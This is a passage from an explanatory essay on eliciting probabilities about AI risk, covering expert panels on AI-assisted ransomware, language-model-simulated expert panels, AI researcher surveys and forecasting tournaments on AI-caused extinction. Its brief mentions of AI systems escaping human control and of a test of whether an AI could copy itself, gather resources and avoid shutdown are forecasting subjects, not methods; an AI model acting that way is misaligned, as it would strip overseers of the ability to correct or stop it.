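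The panel judged ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. For each estimate, the experts answered IDEA's four questions and gave their reasons in writing. They went through all 50 twice, in their own time, with an online workshop in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the method in full, says one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

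The analysts then multiplied the answers together. In simplified form,

expected yearly harm = criminal groups × attempts per group × probability of success × harm per success

and the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the separate steps, each judged on the assumption that the step before it succeeded. Suppose researchers supply the "without AI" column in this invented example, and a security specialist answers with the other.

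| Question | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability that step 1 succeeds | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Step 2, if step 1 succeeded | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Step 3, if step 2 succeeded | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Step 4, if step 3 succeeded | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$33.6 million** | **$118.1 million** |

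None of her answers is more than 25% above the baseline, but together they imply that AI makes the harm about three and a half times as large. She never gave that figure, and it might surprise her. Small errors also compound. If all seven of her answers are 10% too high, the combined estimate is nearly twice what it should be. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a general tendency to overrate AI would not.

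The specialist gave every number in the chain, so she was already committed to $118 million in the sense that the forester's first three answers about blight committed her to 0.29. But the forester gave 0.40 when asked directly, and the specialist might likewise give a much lower total if asked directly, then decide that her answer for step 4 had been too generous. Showing each expert the total her answers imply, and letting her revise those answers, would be a sensible addition to this kind of study.

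In the actual calculation, the analysts fitted a curve to each estimate, treating the best guess as the most likely value. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. This keeps each expert's answers together, which can change the result. If one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.8 each and another gives both 0.2, their products are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, although neither expert believes that figure. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

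Even one person's answers may be inconsistent with each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts who judge narrow steps may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the combined result may match no coherent scenario. A single expert answering over a month could easily do the same, picturing a skilled gang at one step and a clumsy one at the next. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

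### Knowledge behind the answers

The experts can hardly have held these probabilities beforehand. In the malware workshop, each probability depended on a puzzle they had just read about and on a model that might not exist. They also had to ask what the question meant, and people can't have a definite credence in a claim while they are unsure what the claim is. They had to ask how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The later method settles this last point by specifying more than nine times out of ten.

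But their answers had some basis. Two members of Group A gave a lower probability for the third puzzle than for the second, although human teams had taken much longer to solve the third. One explained that the third was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve the second would be more useful to criminals. The lower probability would be incoherent if a model that solved the third puzzle could also solve every puzzle ranked as easier. It makes sense if the expert thought the ranking was wrong, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

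The ransomware panel drew on similar knowledge. Some experts argued that newcomers to ransomware struggle less with technical skill than with being accepted by established groups, which AI wouldn't change. Others pointed out that criminals already set their demands according to a company's size, so better software might not bring in much more money. These are beliefs about how crime works that the experts could well have held for years. They also suggest, at least roughly, which answers should barely change.

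The same beliefs don't determine a number, though. The panel disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many groups would take part, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. When estimating the chance of getting a victim to pay, many experts found it hard to say whether a model that was good at programming would also be good at negotiating.

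The written record also contains some odd answers. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same figure at all five levels of AI ability, perhaps out of carelessness or because they believed AI would make no further difference to that quantity.

A small test provides better evidence that at least one expert had something definite in mind. Before estimating the effects of AI, the SaferAI researchers who developed the method asked a security expert to review 12 probabilities for attacks without AI. They had secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and he objected to all three. Like the people who rejected absurd curves for the central bank's interest rate, he could recognise a wrong number without necessarily having the right one in mind. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the researchers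 had moved the three figures and how many of the genuine ones he would also have disputed.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalyses the ransomware panel's answers and written reasons, and is the best source on how they changed between rounds. On its measure of spread, disagreement fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second. Yet under 1% of the written reasons mention the group's average or its feedback. Even if all of those came from the second round, they would make up only a percent or two of that round's reasons. Because the experts so rarely wrote that the others' answers had influenced them, we can't tell from their reasons how much of the convergence was learning and how much was deference.

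### Panels without people

Human panels for all nine risk models would have taken far more expert time than was available. Murray and colleagues therefore wrote descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, produce estimates in the role of each one. They used only one round because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

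On the ransomware questions, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by a factor of more than ten. Halving three quantities in the chain, for example, cuts the total to one-eighth, so two panels can agree closely on most of the questions and still give a client very different estimates of total risk.

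The researchers used only simulated panels to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight risk models, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In two of the eight, expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts' reasons suggested that unreliable AI tools might hinder the criminals. It was also partly a side effect of the curves, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

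For quantities, the analysts used a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline runs from 0 to 130 and its most likely value is 20. Its average is then 35. If a simulated expert keeps the 20 but narrows the range to 10–36, the average falls to 21. The estimate of harm drops by 40% although the best guess hasn't changed, which is a clear case of the procedure building the number.

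### Testing a simulated panel

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, much as Cooke's classical model uses seed questions. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's score and had a panel of five simulated specialists estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two commercial models from 2025, the estimates were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores. The correlation between estimates and true scores was at least 0.91 on every benchmark.

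When asked to recall the Cybench scores without any context, the models were off by 19 and 13 points, against 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test, which suggests they had not simply memorised those scores. The panels were worse at expressing uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

A good estimator should also do worse with less evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations on two benchmarks fell to −0.22 and −0.40. They can fall below zero because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses near that average will guess low when the hidden score is high. Cooke found a similar bias in tests that remove one seed question at a time. Restoring the systems' names produced most of the improvement, because the models could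 then use what they had learned about those systems in training.

These results show that simulated panels can make good use of evidence, but we can infer much less from them about the panels' estimates of crime. Predicting one system's score from those of its close relatives is fairly easy, and the panels answered in a single round, so the test didn't involve feedback or revision. A benchmark score is also a poor seed question for a target such as the number of criminal groups in the world.

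Lorenz and Fritz therefore also reran the human studies. On the five puzzles from the malware workshop, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panel was therefore at least 11.6 points from Group B on average. In Murray and colleagues' experiments, simulated experts had tended to match the more conservative human experts instead. When human experts disagree this much, a simulated panel can easily agree with some of them, and the model and prompt may determine which ones.

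The rerun of the ransomware study shows that panels can give similar reasons for very different estimates. At the highest level of AI ability, the human panel's median for the number of criminal groups was 30, up from a baseline of 10, while the GPT-5.1 panel's was 27 and the Opus 4.1 panel's was 175. The two simulated panels listed much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, at similar rates.

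Another gap came from a misreading. The question sheet gave the average ransom among victims who pay, $550,000, and the share who pay, 30%. The human experts took the question to be about the first figure. In each simulated panel, four of the five specialists started from the product of the two, $165,000. The fifth specialist in the Opus 4.1 panel read the question as the humans had and estimated $575,000. After receiving feedback that this was an outlier, the specialist lowered the estimate to $275,000, so the exchange of views removed the correct reading from the panel. When the researchers reworded the question, all the first estimates at the lowest level of ability came within 6% of $550,000.

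With Opus 4.1, the $165,000 appeared in the model's intermediate reasoning but not in the reasons it gave for its answers. The researchers could find the cause because they had kept the intermediate reasoning. A facilitator has no such record for human experts, which is a good reason to ask them how they understood a question before they answer it.

### What agreement can show

In the ransomware rerun, different specialists simulated by the same model gave first estimates only 2.4 points apart on average, and feedback reduced this gap to 0.5. When different models simulated the same specialist, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Agreement among five specialists simulated by one model is therefore closer to repeated estimates from one source than to independent confirmation. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences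 between models.

They also reran a study of ice sheets and sea level that had used Cooke's classical format, pooling the answers with equal weights. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. The study was old enough that its results could have been in the models' training data, so even closer agreement would have proved little. When the researchers added observations made after the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by between 11% and 28%. Unlike a human panel, a simulated one can be rerun with no memory of its earlier answers. This removes one of the obstacles that Lindley and colleagues saw to measuring beliefs repeatedly, but the repeated measurements would describe a model and a prompt rather than an expert.

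The simulated specialists didn't exist until the researchers wrote their descriptions, so they can't have held credences before the panel. If they still produce probabilities like those of human experts, it must be possible to reach such numbers from the supplied evidence and general knowledge, without having held them in advance. The human experts' agreement with one another would then be weaker evidence that they held their probabilities beforehand. The simulated results wouldn't show that the humans reached their answers in the same way. Language models learn from people's writing, including that of security experts, and may reproduce experts' opinions as well as their knowledge.

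Both kinds of panel also start from the same baseline. In the malware workshop, anyone who believed that a weak model would barely help had to answer slightly above 25%, so close agreement on the easiest puzzle was almost guaranteed. Varying the baseline on the question sheet for both kinds of panel would show how much their agreement on the other puzzles also depends on it.

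## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, emails people who publish at leading AI venues and asks how soon machines will match humans and how bad the outcome might be. Respondents get no baseline, dossier or chance to talk to one another. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked similar questions of experts and practised forecasters, but had some of them debate for months before recording their final answers. Neither group can check its estimates of human extinction against known cases.

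### Two dates for the same machines

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the survey recruits.

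The survey covers two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of each milestone.

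| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | around 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The forecast date for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet in the latest survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts assigns each respondent a milestone at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

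One possible cause is what respondents think about just before they answer. When the occupation question comes first, they consider several specific jobs, including one they expect to be among the last that machines take over. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. If she had already settled on a date when machines could do anything a person can, thinking about surgeons shouldn't have moved it by decades.

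The two dates have at least moved in the same direction since 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the task date moved 12 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in the next survey. Respondents seem to have reacted to the same advances in AI whichever question they got. They may have had a fairly definite view of which way the dates should move, but a much vaguer view of what the dates should be. Before 2022, by contrast, the occupation date moved about 28 years later while the task date hardly changed.

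The way the survey asks for a date also matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the question. With "fixed probabilities", respondents say in how many years the chance of a milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With "fixed years", they say how likely the milestone is within 10 years, 20 years and some longer period. A researcher who thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should say "20 years" in the first version and "50%" in the second, but the fixed-years version tends to produce later dates. Respondents may give a small probability when asked about the next ten years, and a date within their lifetime when asked when the chance will reach 50%.

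To combine the two versions, the analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The results can differ a good deal from what a typical respondent wrote. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a headline figure of 120 years for a 50% chance of automating all jobs, but the median answer to the fixed-probabilities version was 100 years. Averaging also hides disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents' 50% dates ranged from about 2045 to after 2120.

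AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing this spread and combining the answers about tasks and occupations. Showing the spread is clearly an improvement. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions are imperfect ways of asking about the same event, and it stops readers from quoting only the date they like. But a date halfway between 2042 and 2098 would be even further from anything either group of respondents said.

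### One catastrophe, several wordings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports answers to three versions of a question about catastrophe. In each, the catastrophe is human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What the respondent judged in October 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the catastrophe | 5% | 16.2% |
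| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so each person's own beliefs may have been coherent. But the wording evidently affected the answers, as the choice of categories did in O'Hagan's medal exercise. The phrase "human inability to control" describes how the disaster might happen. A respondent may have known this already but might not have thought of it if she had read the shorter version. In that case the wording helped her use her knowledge, but the question still helped form her 10% estimate.

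The 100-year version is also narrower than the first, and its mean was slightly lower, as it should be. So the respondents weren't answering at random, though they responded more sensibly to a deadline than to a suggested cause.

In the December 2024 survey, the first version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%, with 51% giving the catastrophe a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving it at least 25%. The first version's median had doubled in just over a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. The doubled median is weak evidence that typical concern doubled, because people mostly answer such questions with round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. If about two dozen of the 1,489 had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median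 would have been below 10%.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100% even when each respondent's probabilities do. The 2016 survey asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the last. The median answers were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%. This can happen because the median for one outcome needn't come from the same person as the median for another.

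This weakens some complaints about the respondents' logic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the 2023 results for a list of possible developments by 2043 are not close to a consistent set of probabilities. The group's numbers may be inconsistent even if no individual respondent's were. He has a stronger objection about the speed of progress after machines can do every task. Respondents typically gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point. Mowshowitz argues that such machines would be vastly better already. Someone could defend the 10% by taking "vastly" to mean something very demanding, but an answer that depends so much on one adverb is hard to treat as a belief the respondent already had.

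### Four months of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more than forecasters' first impressions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on a subject related to existential risk, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events.

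Participants first made forecasts privately. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, discussed the questions and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers mixed the two groups in new teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's written arguments and could revise once more. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. It also asked people to predict what others would say, because it could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes in 2022.

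The final medians for events by 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI specialists' 3% is fairly close to the 5% from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which each researcher answered once, without discussion. The survey question also included severe disempowerment and set no deadline, and both differences should raise the probability. So four months of structured argument may have left the AI specialists with roughly the number they would have given in a few minutes. The superforecasters went through the same process, and their median was about an eighth of the specialists'.

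The medians also don't show how widely individuals disagreed. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction caused by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the design was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and so lead everyone to good estimates. But neither group changed the other's views much, and on AI, at least, they finished far apart.

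If people kept the same number through months of incentives, opposing arguments and team discussion, they may have had something definite to report, which would support the discovery view. But everybody gave a number at the start, as in an IDEA panel, so they may instead have been defending a probability they made up in June.

A third explanation fits neither stubbornness nor discovery very well. A superforecaster may have believed in June that speculative arguments about new technology are usually wrong. This belief would lead her to give a low probability to human extinction from AI and to discount most of what the AI specialists then told her. She would have brought this way of judging arguments to the tournament and kept it, and it would have made her answer low whether or not she had ever thought about extinction from AI.

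Good forecasters don't all give AI catastrophe a low probability. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, readers discuss why Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, had estimated much higher risks from AI. One commenter suggests that Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, but says that these are guesses. The two groups also forecast differently defined events, so the size of their disagreement isn't clear.

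### Percentages and odds

An estimate that doesn't change under argument can still depend heavily on how the question is asked. As part of its work on the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with college graduates from the general public. Some gave the probability of extinction as a percentage, while others gave it as odds of one in some number and saw the odds of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, for comparison.

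Changing the format from percentages to odds lowered the median answer from a few percent to less than one in ten million, a factor of more than a hundred thousand. This gap is far larger than the one between the prostate cancer specialists' two answers.

The experiment changed two things at once, the scale and the comparisons. People who answer in percentages may say 1% or 5% to mean "very unlikely", since many would never think of writing 0.00001%. In that case, the percentage format would overstate a probability that they already believed was tiny. But a list of very rare events suggests that extinction belongs among them, so the odds format may have lowered the answers of people who had no definite view. Testing odds without the comparisons, and percentages with them, would help separate the two effects.

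Neither explanation supports the idea that these people had one probability and gave it, even roughly, in both formats. Someone who believed the chance was 3% would presumably notice that "one in ten million" was wrong. More plausibly, most of them arrived with a belief like "it probably won't happen, but I can't rule it out" and used the format to turn it into a number.

Experts and superforecasters might do better than the public, since superforecasters have practice in telling 0.1% from 1% and AI researchers may have thought about the subject for years. But the AI Impacts respondents also answered in percentages, and many of their answers were round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Asking a random half of the sample for odds instead would cost little, and would be one of the most informative tests of whether researchers' estimates of extinction mean more than "small but worrying".

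### Choosing people because they disagree

The institute next had a smaller group discuss a single risk for longer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. In the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, discussing them and looking for questions that might settle their disagreement.

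A worried group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end.

The institute had picked participants for their strong views, so this stability is weak evidence about people with less settled opinions. But it helps to rule out misunderstanding as the main cause of the disagreement. If the two sides had meant different things by the question, or had never heard each other's best arguments, eight weeks should have brought them much closer. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to different expectations about the more distant future and to different general outlooks.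 The worried participants, for instance, gave more credit to theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do, while the sceptics wanted more evidence before accepting a large departure from how the world has usually worked.

The groups were much closer over a longer time horizon. For a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was about 30% and the worried group's about 40%. Many sceptics apparently thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger would take much longer to arrive, or that people would have time to respond. They may well have held that view before the project began. Their 0.12% forecast for 2100 reflects only a small part of it and, read alone, suggests that they thought AI was almost harmless. That forecast also mixes a belief about AI with a belief about how fast the world changes.

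### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every few months. In June 2026, the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a round from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires an AI system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

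Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. Her overall probability of arrival by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until some later year. Summarizing the experts' answers as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore misreport them.

The experts were also predicting a judgement by the panel rather than the event itself. A vote gives forecasters a definite way to decide when a vague milestone has arrived, but it changes what the answer means. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake.

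Two experts could both answer 23% and believe quite different things. One might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The first expert gives rapid progress, as most readers understand it, almost no chance. Neither has misreported anything, but the published probability of 23% described only the second expert's view, and nobody could tell from the number which view an expert held.

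The same panel also forecasts questions that will have clear answers within a few years. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a system can complete at a given success rate. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that some system would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters had usually expected less from AI than the experts did.

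METR added a new model from Anthropic to its results on May 8, 2026, towards the end of the survey period, so only people who answered late could have seen that result. This matters little for a question about 2030, but much more for one about the end of 2026, for which the three groups gave median answers between 3 and 3.5 hours.

### Why extinction has no seed questions

Nobody can use Cooke's classical model to weight these forecasters, because there are no seed questions about human extinction. Extinction has never happened, and no one would survive to score the forecasts if it did.

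Old forecasts of extinction don't help us weight forecasters either. Suppose we had a thousand estimates from the past century of the chance that humanity would die out within ten years. Every question we could score would have the answer "no", however great the danger had been, because only survivors can score forecasts. Someone who always said 0% would get the best possible score, so performance weights based on these forecasts would favor the least worried forecasters, whether or not they had judged the danger correctly.

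Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group's forecasts to trust. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of surviving the risk from AI at 99.62%, and its AI experts put it at 97%. If humanity survives, the outcome favours the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who had thought the two groups equally credible would then find the superforecasters only very slightly more credible. It would take more than a hundred independent centuries of survival to favour them by 20 to 1. The gap was much wider in the adversarial collaboration, but a single century of survival would still favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25.

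*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, argues that those answers will come only when it's too late. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Because he published that figure, anyone who asked him to join an expert panel now could compare his answer with a number he had already committed to. The comparison would be unusually good evidence for the first test of discovery, that the credence existed before the question, but it would not help decide whether 50% is too high.

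Analysts could look for substitutes in past pandemics, industrial accidents and near-misses with nuclear weapons, which all have known outcomes, much as they used one oyster parasite to learn about another. But a forecaster could judge chemical plant accidents very well and still misjudge machines more capable than any person, because none of those cases involved a danger that could plan. The misuse estimates that researchers made with IDEA are a little easier to check, because ransomware attacks are frequent and investigators can count them.

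### What near-term questions can test

The remaining option is to score people on questions about AI that will soon have answers, and check whether their scores are informative about their long-run estimates. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for such questions, and the best they found was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would conclude that some AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even this answer to close only a small part of the gap between their estimates.

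In an invented example, a worried forecaster gives a finding, C, a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% if C happens and 16% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 16%, or 20%. A sceptic gives C a 20% chance, and puts the risk at 0.4% with C and 0.05% without it, which comes to 0.12%. If C happens, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, from 0.12% to 0.4%, but the worried forecaster's rises to 24%, so the gap between them grows from about 20 points to nearly 24. The outcome tests how well each of them predicted C, but not their estimates of the risk of catastrophe given C, where they disagree most.

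A near-term question is informative about extinction to the extent that the forecaster's long-run estimate depends on the answer. Forecasts of AI capabilities help estimate how soon dangerous systems could exist, and they can show that a forecaster has consistently underestimated progress. They are much less informative about whether people would keep control of those systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with outcomes on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Experts had given probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% to results as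 good as those language models achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had given about 9%, 7% and 20%. An AI system also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

This counts against one argument for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction, that their record on other subjects would carry over to AI. But the four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts were surprised too. If they underestimated progress in 2022, their 3% estimate could be too low, unless better systems also turn out to be easier to control.

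The institute also ran a more direct test by comparing individuals. It found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions, which covered the next three years, and how high they put the long-run risks. If performance weights were based on these 38 questions, the combined estimate of extinction risk would probably stay near the unweighted average, because worried and unworried participants would be about equally likely to receive high weights.

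The lack of a relationship could mean that skill at near-term forecasting has little to do with judging extinction risk, or that 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are too few to reveal a modest connection. More questions on AI alone would help, and the expert panel is producing them. Its forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be checked, but the medians of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters are too close to show which group understands AI better. Individual forecasts should be more useful than the medians if the institute scores the same people often enough to tell skill from luck.
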